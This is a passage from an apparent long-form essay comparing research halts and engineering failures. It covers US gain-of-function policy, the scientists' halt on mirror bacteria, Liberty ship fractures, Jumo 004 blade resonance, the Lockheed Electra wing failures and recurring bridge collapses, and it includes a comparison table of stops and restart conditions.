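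The microbiologists' society argues that the ban will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see money spent on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government responds that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products and allows faster review in a declared emergency. These provisions protect a vaccine project once an outbreak has started but do less for the basic research that would have to come years earlier.

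According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases in October 2026 but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended in 2025 paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body, with deadlines in October and November 2026. Forty projects were still suspended in September, about half of them on tuberculosis. Once the review procedure exists, reviewers can clear some of these projects, but not research that falls under the ban. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but they have not said what evidence would persuade them to fund the banned research again.

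## The halt on mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, although some of them had spent years working towards it. Mirror bacteria do not exist, and biologists probably could not make one before the mid-2030s. Flu researchers, by contrast, stopped work after they had made the viruses that caused alarm.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

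Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Living things rely almost entirely on one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units.

Handedness matters because biological molecules have to fit together to work. Mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because the body's enzymes cannot break it down. Drug companies are interested in mirror molecules for much the same reason. A mirror version of a small protein lasts longer in the body and usually provokes a milder immune reaction.

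A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all its handed molecules reversed. Its parts would still fit each other, so on its own it should work just like the ordinary bacterium it mirrored. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that it could never evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once.

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. It might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply. Some white blood cells detect invaders with receptors that are themselves handed, so they might not recognize mirror molecules. After detecting an invader, these cells cut up its proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies.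 People born without just one important part of the immune system often die young.

Viruses and amoebae limit ordinary bacteria in the environment, but they too depend on molecules that fit those of the bacteria. Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food around them, which would slow their growth, but they could still live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural enemies. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

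### How the researchers changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror protein, but biologists thought the prospect too remote to worry about. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls that everybody "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

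Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began looking into the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with global catastrophes. In February 2022 he explained his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the argument to ecologists and immunologists, hoping for the same. By early 2024 a growing group was trying to prove that mirror bacteria would not be an existential threat. Relman later said they had looked for "a fatal flaw in our logic" and could not find one, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*.

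Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant from the foundation to work on mirror cells, was among those who changed their minds, as was Glass. The two wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they did not call for bans "often or lightly". They were arguing against their own earlier plans, which is some evidence that the concern was sincere.

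The 38 authors came from ten countries and included two Nobel laureates. Alongside the article, many of them published a 299-page technical report. They judged that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", and that funders refuse to support attempts.

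At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed to resume work once they had a plan for containing it. Adamala and colleagues reject containment as a solution for mirror bacteria. They argue that safeguards built into a mirror bacterium could fail through evolution or human error, and that even if they held, other people could copy the method and leave out the safeguards. On this view, only evidence about the danger itself could justify a restart.

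### A halt without a moratorium

In February 2025, nearly 100 people at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. More than 100 scientists discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. In July, a draft report from UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Participants at a meeting in Manchester in September examined the technologies that might lead to a mirror organism, and a workshop at the National Academies in Washington followed at the end of the month.

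Some American funders acted on the warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar refusal in November 2025. Britain's public research funder did less. It added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror*.

Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They could not know about secret work. The halt consists of separate decisions by scientists and funders, and no authority has made it binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared even a narrow moratorium on work aimed directly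 at mirror life.

In the workshop's proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo, who has helped to write policy on human gene editing, warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition, and that UNESCO's would have no means of enforcement. The condition proposed in *Science* partly meets her first objection, because it makes restarting depend on evidence about danger. But it does not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Esvelt thinks the pause should perhaps last indefinitely. Many supporters of the halt probably see it more as a ban that new evidence could overturn than as a pause they expect to end.

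The proceedings do not settle the matter, because they record individual participants' opinions, which the National Academies do not endorse. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the *Science* authors advise, requested and paid for the workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate held at the World Health Organization, notes that public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have supported much of the recent effort to raise the alarm. This funding is a good reason to want checks by people with other funders, though it does not make the biological argument wrong.

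In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with members from many countries including China and the United States, was still preparing its recommendations in November. That month *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists might now have a way to detect mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had asked for research on detection, although they doubted that any countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems.

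### Where to draw the line

Few scientists now defend making a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about how close researchers should come to making one. The *Science* paper proposed preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but placing no new restrictions on other research with mirror molecules, such as work on drugs.

Adamala and some others would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in every cell, and she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward once a mirror version existed. At the Washington workshop, Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, also suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. But he doubts that mirror organisms are coming soon or would be dangerous, and told Ornes that as a threat to humanity they were "about position 382 on my list".

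Sebastian Oehm, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, wants the line drawn well before the final step, though he does not say exactly where. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he argues that if the line lies just before that step, crossing it even slightly puts the world at risk. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he also has a reason to want any ban to exclude research on molecules.

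In *Nature*, Ting Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, makes the fullest case for continuing. Dozens of mirror molecules are already candidates for treating cancer, infections and other diseases. A mirror ribosome could speed up the search for drugs by quickly producing many more of these molecules. Zhu also suggests long-lasting enzymes that break down plastic, and DNA that stores data without decaying.

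He thinks critics underestimate how far this work is from a living cell. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain anyone had reported. The group has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from succeeding. That ribosome would make only short proteins, whereas a cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has yet described.

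Biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu proposes treating the first such cell as a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he expects governments would still have time to write rules and would know more by then. He compares limits on today's research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

The comparison is weak because people could switch off a dangerous power network but might not be able to recall a microbe that has spread. The checkpoint is a better idea, but the time left after it would depend on how many mirror components scientists had made by then, and Zhu's own research would add to them. Oehm fears that if the discussion waits too long, "the research will have already been done".

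Zhu has a stronger argument about how much work separates a mirror ribosome from a mirror cell. Participants in Washington listed this as an open question, and Oehm himself says nobody can yet make even an ordinary synthetic ribosome that works well enough for a cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but he could accept them for manufacturing if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell. His compromise would keep most of the medical benefit, but it would depend on every laboratory obeying that condition and would give up some of the safety margin that Oehm wants.

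### When the test is the hazard

Engineers at Farnborough could safely pressurise a Comet cabin until it burst by testing it in a tank of water with nobody aboard. The most direct test of a mirror bacterium would be to make one and expose animals, plants and soil microbes to it, but that would create the organism people fear, and the first success would show others how to make it. The group on animal DNA at Asilomar had faced a similar problem, but biologists later found a fairly safe test using weakened bacteria and a virus that laboratories already handled. Mirror bacteria have no natural relative to test instead, so evidence has to come from individual molecules, ordinary bacteria and calculation.

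The evidence about food is the strongest. Many ordinary bacteria grow well in the laboratory on nutrients that have no handedness. Their mirror versions should do the same, because reversing every part of the cell doesn't change how it reacts with these nutrients. It is less certain whether a particular soil or animal contains enough of them.

The evidence about immunity is mixed. Mirror proteins failed to trigger antibodies in some experiments, but David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, cites animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Other scientists point to glycans, the sugar chains that coat cells and help the immune system tell the body's own cells from invaders. Glycans occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms in nature, so the immune system might recognise a mirror bacterium by its coat. Nobody has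 tested whether the body would make antibodies against proteins on the surface of a mirror cell.

In 2025, Fady and a colleague used computer simulations and found that few existing antibiotics would be likely to work on mirror bacteria. Perrin replies that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. Both could be right, since a few effective drugs might be enough to treat many patients, though doctors could not treat forests and wild animals with them.

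Researchers can study several questions about mirror bacteria without making a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for laboratory studies of antibiotics and of immune responses to mirror molecules. Fady thinks the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check". Participants in Washington suggested giving agreed mirror components to animals or lab-grown miniature organs, including in repeated doses over a long period. They also wanted to know more about immunity in insects and plants, and about the microbes and viruses now living in soil and water.

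Such tests could understate or overstate the danger. A mirror protein does not multiply, so an animal that clears a single dose might still be overwhelmed by a growing infection. But a whole cell carries many molecules, and the immune system might detect one that experiments on separate proteins left out.

Mirror bacteria would have to find food, escape immune systems and predators, and spread to cause the worst outcome. Strong evidence that any one of these was impossible would be reassuring, but each experiment covers only a few molecules or species. A few years of work could therefore change estimates of the danger to people considerably, but would reveal much less about the danger to whole ecosystems. Esvelt argues that the main uncertainty is now which mirror bacterium would be worst, not whether mirror life is dangerous. That seems too confident, because the immune tests have not been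 done yet.

### Why stopping has cost so little

Nobody was selling anything made by mirror bacteria, and few laboratories had the long-term goal of creating them. Their main practical use would have been making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. The halt also allowed research on those molecules and on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

Little money was at stake. The Congressional Research Service found two US grants for work on mirror cells, awarded in 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together, but could not verify how much the European Union and China had spent. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost of making mirror life at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. The US grants are less than 1 per cent of the lower figure. The technical report estimated that making mirror life within a decade would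 cost much more, an amount comparable to the Human Genome Project's $3.8 billion.

Stopping at the mirror ribosome would have greater drawbacks. Zhu's group has worked on one for about a decade, and drug developers would lose a possible source of new molecules. The Congressional Research Service also warns that if only the United States imposed a moratorium, scientists might move to other countries. The drawbacks would grow if a mirror ribosome began producing useful drugs, because companies and patients would then depend on it.

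## Welded ships, early jet engines and the Lockheed Electra: building went on

Scientists gave up little by stopping work on mirror bacteria because nobody depended on them yet. In the Second World War the Allies depended heavily on American cargo ships, and shipyards kept launching them after several had cracked open. German engineers kept developing a jet engine while its turbine blades were breaking. In 1960 American airlines kept flying the Lockheed Electra after two had lost wings in the air. In all three cases, engineers found the cause without a complete halt.

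### Ships that broke in the cold

Eighteen American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, simply designed cargo ships that the yards welded instead of riveted. A yard could finish one in about 50 days, less than a fifth of the time older methods took, according to Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships*. The aim was to build ships faster than German submarines could sink them.

In a riveted hull, a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate because the next plate is a separate piece of steel. Welding turns the whole hull into one piece, so a crack can keep going. Petroski, writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction, notes that welded ships broke up in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ones. Shipbuilders had switched to welding without knowing that riveted joints had been protecting ships from the steel's weaknesses.

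In January 1943 the new tanker Schenectady split almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon. The air temperature was 23°F (−5°C), according to Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality*. The British welding institute TWI gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 MPa, just over a quarter of the stress at which mild steel yields. Investigators partly blamed poor welding. They also questioned the steel, although steel of the same quality had worked well in riveted ships.

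According to TWI, the government's board of investigation considered 4,694 welded merchant ships in its final report of 1946 and found that 970, about one in five, had fractured. The most serious class of fracture affected 127 ships, according to UNC Charlotte. *Liberty ships and welded merchant vessel failures (WWII)*, a set of welding course notes, quotes the report's finding that 24 hulls broke completely, 26 people died and eight ships were lost, which is one in nearly 600 of the ships considered.

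Other totals differ, partly because some people counted ships and others counted incidents or separate cracks. Kiel University counts 1,250 ships with brittle fractures. *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008) summarises a book that lists 785 incidents on 558 ships by September 1944 and 1,442 on 972 ships by April 1946, so cracking continued long after the Schenectady had made the problem obvious.

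Stopping the yards would have left the Allies short of ships, and a cracked ship could usually reach port for repairs. But building quickly also made the steel harder to trust. The New York Journal-American reported on a wartime hearing about the cracks, held by a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman. A surveyor from the American Bureau of Shipping told the senators that the country had too few qualified independent inspectors, so the steel's reliability depended almost entirely on its makers' integrity.

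### Stopping cracks before explaining them

Engineers noticed that cracks generally stopped at riveted or especially strong seams, so they added such barriers to the hulls. One was the gunwale bar, which ran along the edge where the deck meets the side. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship with gunwale bars failed in service, and no ship with any anti-fracture device failed before the end of the war.

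The barriers may not fully explain that record. Many ships got them late and so had less time to fail, and builders also rounded the square corners of the cargo hatches, where stress concentrated and many cracks began. Still, the barriers had the great advantage of working wherever a crack started and whatever caused it.

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge University, studied why the steel broke. Warm steel stretches before it tears, which uses up energy and slows a crack. Below a certain temperature, the same steel snaps with hardly any stretching. Metallurgists call this change the ductile-brittle transition. Tipper showed that the steel was at fault as well as the welding, because some wartime plate became brittle at temperatures that ships met in the North Atlantic.

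The expression that governed crack growth in the Comet's skin also shows why this matters. A crack runs through a plate when

σ√(πa) = K

Here σ is the stress, a is half the length of the crack and K is the steel's toughness. Suppose K is 120 MPa√m in warm steel and 30 in cold. At the Schenectady's deck stress of 68 MPa, a crack would have to be about 2 metres long to run in the warm steel, but only 12 centimetres long in the cold. At a hatch corner, where the stress is higher, a much shorter crack would be enough.

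The board attributed a quarter of the 2,504 fractures recorded by August 1945 to faulty workmanship, according to UNC Charlotte. More generally, it blamed the fractures on notches that designers or welders had left in the structure, and on steel that could not tolerate notches at the temperatures the ships sailed in. The National Bureau of Standards tested plates from fractured ships, and the Ship Structure Committee circulated the results to other researchers.

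Steelmakers did not begin producing tougher steel specially for welded ships until after the war. By then thousands of ships made from the old steel were at sea. In 1952 two wartime tankers, the Pendleton and the Fort Mercer, split in two off Cape Cod within hours of each other, and owners then reinforced the surviving tankers of that type with steel straps. The yards had kept up production partly by continuing to use the old steel, which left later crews with a weakness that tougher steel would have reduced.

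### Why turbine blades broke at certain speeds

In a jet engine, hot gas from the combustion chambers drives a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim. The gas flows unevenly, so a blade gets a push each time it passes a chamber. Struts in the gas stream also disturb the flow. If the pushes arrive at the blade's natural frequency, resonance builds up the vibration until fatigue breaks the blade.

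The number of pushes per second is

f = n × N / 60

where N is the engine's speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and n is the number of pushes in each revolution. The German Jumo 004, which powered the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter, had six combustion chambers. At its original top speed of 9,000 rpm the turbine turned 150 times a second, so each blade felt 900 pushes a second. Three struts behind the turbine added to the trouble, because the second harmonic of their disturbance also came six times per revolution.

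Engineers look for dangerous speeds with a Campbell diagram, named after Wilfred Campbell, who studied vibration in steam turbines at General Electric in the 1920s. It plots frequency against engine speed. The blade's natural frequency appears as a nearly level line, which rises slightly because the outward pull of rotation stiffens the blade. Each value of n gives a straight line sloping up from zero, and resonance can occur wherever one of these lines crosses the blade's line.

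Suppose one blade vibrates naturally at 900 cycles a second and a stiffer one at 950. Ignoring the slight rise with speed, their lines cross at these engine speeds:

| Pushes per revolution | Blade at 900 cycles a second | Blade at 950 cycles a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18,000 rpm | 19,000 rpm |
| 6 | 9,000 rpm | 9,500 rpm |
| 9 | 6,000 rpm | 6,333 rpm |
| 12 | 4,500 rpm | 4,750 rpm |

The softer blade resonates with the six chambers exactly at top speed, when a pilot most needs the engine. The engine also passes through 4,500 and 6,000 rpm as it speeds up, but it doesn't have to stay at those speeds, and the higher harmonics are usually weaker.

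The production version of the Jumo had passed several 100-hour tests in 1943 when a series of engines developed vibration problems, according to Fandom's *Junkers Jumo 004*. Engineers had a musician stroke the blades with a violin bow and identify the notes, to find the blades' natural frequencies. A blade vibrating at 900 cycles a second sounds slightly sharper than the A at 880, so a trained ear could pick out a blade whose frequency was a few per cent off.

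In December the air ministry called in Max Bentele, a specialist in blade vibration. The engine's makers then gave the blades more taper, shortened them by a millimetre and cut the top speed to 8,700 rpm. Taper removes metal near the tip, where its weight slows the vibration most. A blade's frequency varies roughly with the inverse square of its length, so taking a millimetre off a 120-millimetre blade would raise its frequency by about 1.7 per cent. Cutting the top speed reduced the number of pushes from 900 to 870 a second. With the stiffer blade in the example, resonance would lie 9 per cent above the new top speed.

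A blade resonating at 900 cycles a second goes through a million cycles in less than 19 minutes. The Comet lost near Elba had taken nearly two years to fail, because each flight pressurised its cabin only once. Engineers with a faulty jet engine on a test stand could let it fail with nobody on board, expect an answer within hours and try another blade the same week.

The Jumo, however, was not a clear case of building without a pause. Full production began only in early 1944, and according to Fandom, the setbacks were the main factor in delaying the Me 262. Germany's need for the fighter kept the engineers working, but they still had to make the repair. In Britain, the jet pioneer Frank Whittle also struggled with turbine blade failures but kept developing his engines.

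### Two Electras lose their wings

The Electra entered service in January 1959 and flew about 100 miles an hour faster than any piston-engined airliner. On 29 September that year a Braniff Electra lost its left wing over Buffalo, Texas, killing all 34 people aboard. Investigators could not find out why the wing had broken off. Airlines kept flying the type at full speed for almost six months. On 17 March 1960 a Northwest Electra lost its right wing over Indiana, killing 63.

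Three days later the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, cut the maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. But members of the team investigating the Northwest crash pointed out that the flight engineer on the Braniff aircraft had logged a speed of 275 knots minutes before it broke up, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *The Electra Enigma*. On 25 March the FAA lowered the limit to 225 knots and ordered airlines to switch off the autopilot, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*.

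The Civil Aeronautics Board, a separate agency that investigated crashes, wanted to ground every Electra until someone found the cause. Its staff at the Indiana crash site refused to fly home in one. At a closed meeting in Washington, Northwest's president, Donald Nyrop, said he would ground his fleet voluntarily. Other airlines protested that public opinion would then force them to do the same, and they talked him out of it. The encyclopedia article *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation* describes the meeting, at which nobody took minutes.

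In April the Board again recommended grounding the Electras, this time until airlines had inspected all those in the United States. Of the first 41 inspected, 39 had damaged rivets in the clips that held the wing skin to the ribs. Lockheed thought this was normal, but the Board took it as a sign that the wings were weakening early. Elwood Quesada, the head of the FAA, had the power to ground the aircraft but refused. He and the Board agreed to keep its recommendation confidential, but Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana revealed it within days and accused Quesada of gambling with passengers' lives.

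On 25 April the FAA announced that inspectors had found every Electra in domestic service safe, according to The Press' *Electras in America* (1960). Quesada wisely kept the speed limit anyway, because nobody yet knew what had broken the wings. If he had accepted the Board's April proposal, the aircraft might have returned to service that week without an explanation, much as the Comet did in March 1954. The speed limit remained until Lockheed had re-evaluated the whole design.

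### How a propeller broke a wing

Lockheed assigned about 250 engineers to the problem. They flew an Electra full of instruments through violent turbulence over the Sierra Nevada, shook another on the ground, and used a computer to solve up to 59 simultaneous equations. On 12 May, eight weeks after the Northwest crash, the company announced that the propellers had started a form of flutter in the wings.

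A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, which responds to a push by turning at right angles to it. Lockheed (1960) describes the motion as seen from behind. A gust tips the propeller upwards. The engine mount pushes it back down, and the gyroscopic effect turns that push into a swing to the left. The mount resists the swing, and this resistance tips the propeller down. The same process then carries it to the right and up again. The hub therefore travels in a circle, in the opposite direction to the propeller's rotation.

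In *Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, the NASA researcher Reed explains that the wobble changes the angle at which the blades meet the air, and that the resulting forces can make the circle grow. Gyroscopic action alone cannot do this. As at Tacoma, the motion grows only above a critical airspeed. Two engineers, Taylor and Browne, had worked this out on paper in 1938, but Reed writes that the effect became a practical concern only after its "rediscovery" in 1960.

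An undamaged Electra had an adequate safety margin. Its propellers wobbled naturally at about 6 cycles a second, well above the wing's frequencies of 3.5 for twisting and 2 for bending. Damage to an engine mount made the wobble larger and slower. If the mount acts like a simple spring, frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a mount with a quarter of its normal stiffness would halve the frequency to 3 cycles a second. Lockheed found that at about that rate the propeller could shake the wing, and the wing's movement would strengthen the wobble until the wing broke.

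At NASA's Langley laboratory, engineers put a one-eighth-scale model in a wind tunnel and loosened one of its outer engines. The wobble became unstable above about 260 knots, according to the *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation* article. Lockheed's tests showed that even with a damaged mount, the wobble would die away at 225 knots or less. The FAA's first speed limit was above the speed at which the model became unstable, but the agency had replaced it with a safe one seven weeks before anyone announced the cause.

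Hard landings probably caused the damage, at least on the Northwest aircraft, whose passengers had complained of one at Chicago that day. Pilots who were accustomed to piston aircraft cut the power well above the runway and glided down. In an Electra, this made the big propellers drag and took away the airflow that helped the wings to lift, so the aircraft dropped. According to the FAA, a broken upper mount did not make the engine sag, so nobody could see the damage during an ordinary walk around the aircraft. The cause of any earlier damage to the Braniff aircraft is less certain.

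Some of the design assumptions had also been wrong. When regulators first approved the Electra, testers measured vibration only on the inboard propellers, because past experience suggested these were under more stress than the outboard ones. A later test with a different make of propeller found the opposite. The re-evaluation also showed that designers had left some loads out of their calculations for the wing ribs and had misjudged how the outboard engines would move in turbulence.

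### The repair

Lockheed added engine mounts so that if one broke, the others would hold. It also replaced single braces with V-shaped ones and fitted thicker panels in the wings. The new parts weighed about 1,400 pounds per aircraft. Finding the cause had cost $2.5 million, and Lockheed paid about $25 million for the repairs.

In October 1960 another Electra crashed at Boston after hitting a flock of starlings. Time reported that no Electra in service had yet been modified, and Hartke called for a grounding again. Within two days Eastern Air Lines' Electra traffic fell by 21 per cent. The wings had nothing to do with this crash, but the government still considered the aircraft unsafe at full speed, so passengers had little reason to trust assurances about it.

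Test pilots then flew the strengthened aircraft for 100 hours of landings, take-offs and dives, once with a deliberately weakened engine mount, according to Time. In January 1961 the FAA announced that modified Electras could return to full speed. Lockheed worked on nine aircraft at once, spending about 20 days on each, and returned the last in July. The FAA notes that no Electra has since crashed because of whirl flutter. New rules in 1964 required designers to show that a propeller would not cause flutter even if part of its engine mount failed.

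The limit had lasted more than nine months, and the cause was known for nearly eight of them. As with the Comet, the repair took much longer than the investigation, but airlines could carry paying passengers in the meantime.

### Why they could keep going

A speed limit could protect the Electra before anyone understood the fault because flying slower reduces many kinds of danger. The force of the air on a wing at a given angle rises with the square of speed, so at 225 knots it is less than half what it is at 324 knots. The limit would have helped whether the wings were fluttering or were simply too weak. Pilots also had long experience of flying airliners at such speeds.

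The Comet had no equally convenient safe range. Lower cabin pressure would have helped, since by Withey's crack-growth law, cutting the stress by a quarter would make the skin last about four times as long. But the Comet would then have had to fly lower, where its engines used much more fuel, or carry passengers in thinner air. In April 1954 nobody knew that cabin pressure was the cause, and lowering it would not have fixed a fault in the engines or controls.

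Captains of the welded ships had no safe speed or temperature they could rely on in a North Atlantic winter, but the ships did give warning. Most cracks did not sink a ship, so engineers could examine hundreds of damaged hulls and see where cracks started and stopped. The Electra gave almost no usable warning, because its wing could break within 30 to 40 seconds of the flutter starting and kill the people who might have described it.

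People accepted the danger in the ships because of the war, but the war did not reduce it. The case for continuing to build was strong, because a shortage of ships could have led to far more deaths than the 26 caused by fractures. The case for keeping the Electra flying was weaker and rested mainly on money. The World Airline Historical Society says that grounding the whole fleet would have been an economic disaster. Slower flights were also a burden, since airlines had to change schedules and perhaps drop the aircraft from some routes, according to Time's *Boosting the Safety Margin*. Many passengers avoided the plane, and American Airlines alone received nearly 2,300 cancellations in the ten days after the Northwest crash.

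No Electra broke up from whirl flutter under the 225-knot limit, so the restriction appears to have led to no deaths. The 63 people on the Northwest flight died earlier, after airlines had flown at full speed for almost six months following the unexplained wing failure on the Braniff flight. A 225-knot limit after the Braniff crash would probably have saved them, but a 275-knot limit might not have.

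## What made people stop, and what let them restart

Regulators limited the Electra's speed only after a second one lost a wing, in Indiana. The Comet stayed on the ground only after a second crash in the Mediterranean, near Naples, and Britain opened its inquiry into box girder bridges only after a second collapse, in Melbourne. These three second failures killed 119 people.

People can attribute a single failure to bad luck. An Indian court blamed the 1953 Comet crash on gusts or the pilot, and the consultants for the Milford Haven bridge called its collapse a once-in-a-lifetime event. When two failures look alike, a shared fault becomes the more likely explanation.

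Biologists stopped work on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria before anything had gone wrong. The table lists stops that followed a failure first, then the pauses in virus research, then stops that came before any harm. The death counts are for the failures that prompted each stop. The entries for the trussed girders and the Electra are restrictions rather than full stops.

| Case | Trigger | Deaths beforehand | Who could enforce it | Length | Restart condition | Question answered? |
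|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trussed railway girders, 1847 | Dee Bridge collapse | 5 | Nobody; officials could only ask | No end date | Strengthen doubtful bridges | Partly |
| Tacoma Narrows replacement, 1940 | Collapse in wind | 0 | The bridge's owner | Nearly 10 years, mostly because of the war | A design that passed model tests | Largely |
| Comet, January 1954 | Crash near Elba | 35 | BOAC | 10 weeks | A list of modifications | No |
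| Comet, April 1954 | Crash near Naples | 56 | The minister, through the certificate | 4½ years for passenger flights | Explain the crashes and correct the aircraft | Yes, in 5 months |
| Electra speed limit, 1960 | Second wing failure | 97 | Federal Aviation Agency | Over 9 months | Find and correct the cause | Yes |
| Box girder bridges, 1971 | Two collapses during construction | 39 | The minister, on trunk roads only | Varied by bridge | Meet the committee's rules | Partly |
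| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Sway under crowds | 0 | The bridge's owner | 20 months | Measure the walkers' force and stop the sway | Yes |
| Enhanced flu viruses, 2012 | Two laboratory-made viruses | 0 | Nobody; leading researchers agreed | 1 year | Time for explanation and for new rules | Not asked |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | Accidents with other germs | 0 | US government, as funder | 3 years | A review of the risks, then a procedure | Partly |
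| Virus research funding, 2025 | Presidential order | None proven | US government, as funder | Continuing for some projects | A new policy and review body | No |
| Britannia tubes, 1845 | No rules for so large a beam | 0 | The engineer and the railway | Nearly 2 years, in part | A model strong enough to scale up | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Argument about possible epidemics | 0 | Nobody; leading researchers agreed | 7 months | Evaluate the hazard or contain it | Only later |
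| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Argument about immunity and ecosystems | 0 | Nobody; some funders refuse grants | Continuing | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger | Not yet |

The number of deaths explains little about whether people stopped. The Millennium Bridge stayed shut for 20 months although nobody had died on it, while the Dee bridge collapse killed five people and led to no general halt.

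The virus pauses belong in the middle because the worrying viruses already existed but had not hurt anyone, and the laboratory accidents of 2014 involved other germs.

The Britannia tubes are the only engineering case in the last group. Stephenson tested them because he had no earlier tube to reassure him. He did no comparable tests for the Dee bridge, for which he had plenty of smaller trussed girders as precedents.

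### Bridges stretched past their theory

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker generalized from contrasts like this in their 1977 study of bridge collapses. They and Petroski describe a cycle in which cautious designers introduce a new type of bridge, and their successors build longer and lighter versions until one exceeds a forgotten limit and falls. Engineers then become cautious again, often with a different type.

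Sibly and Walker found this pattern in five types of bridge: the trussed girder (the Dee, 1847), the truss (the Tay, 1879), the cantilever (Quebec, 1907), the suspension bridge (Tacoma, 1940) and the box girder (1970). They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland was the longest in the world when it opened in 1878. On 28 December 1879 a storm blew its highest spans into the river with a train inside them, killing everyone aboard, at least 59 people. According to American Scientist, the engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a wind force barely one-fifth of what may have hit the bridge that night. A government inspector had passed the bridge after three days of tests in good weather. He wrote that he would like to see a train cross in a high wind, but he did not make that a condition of opening.

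The Quebec Bridge, with a main span of 1,800 feet, would have been the longest cantilever in the world. Griggs explains in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the span by 200 feet and allowed stresses 30 to 50 per cent higher than usual. The contractor's designer then forgot to increase the weight estimate for the longer span. Cooper had also cut the design wind pressure from 56 pounds per square foot to 30, although engineers had adopted the higher figure because of the Tay Bridge collapse. Wind played no part in the Quebec collapse, but the change shows how engineers can forget a lesson within a generation.

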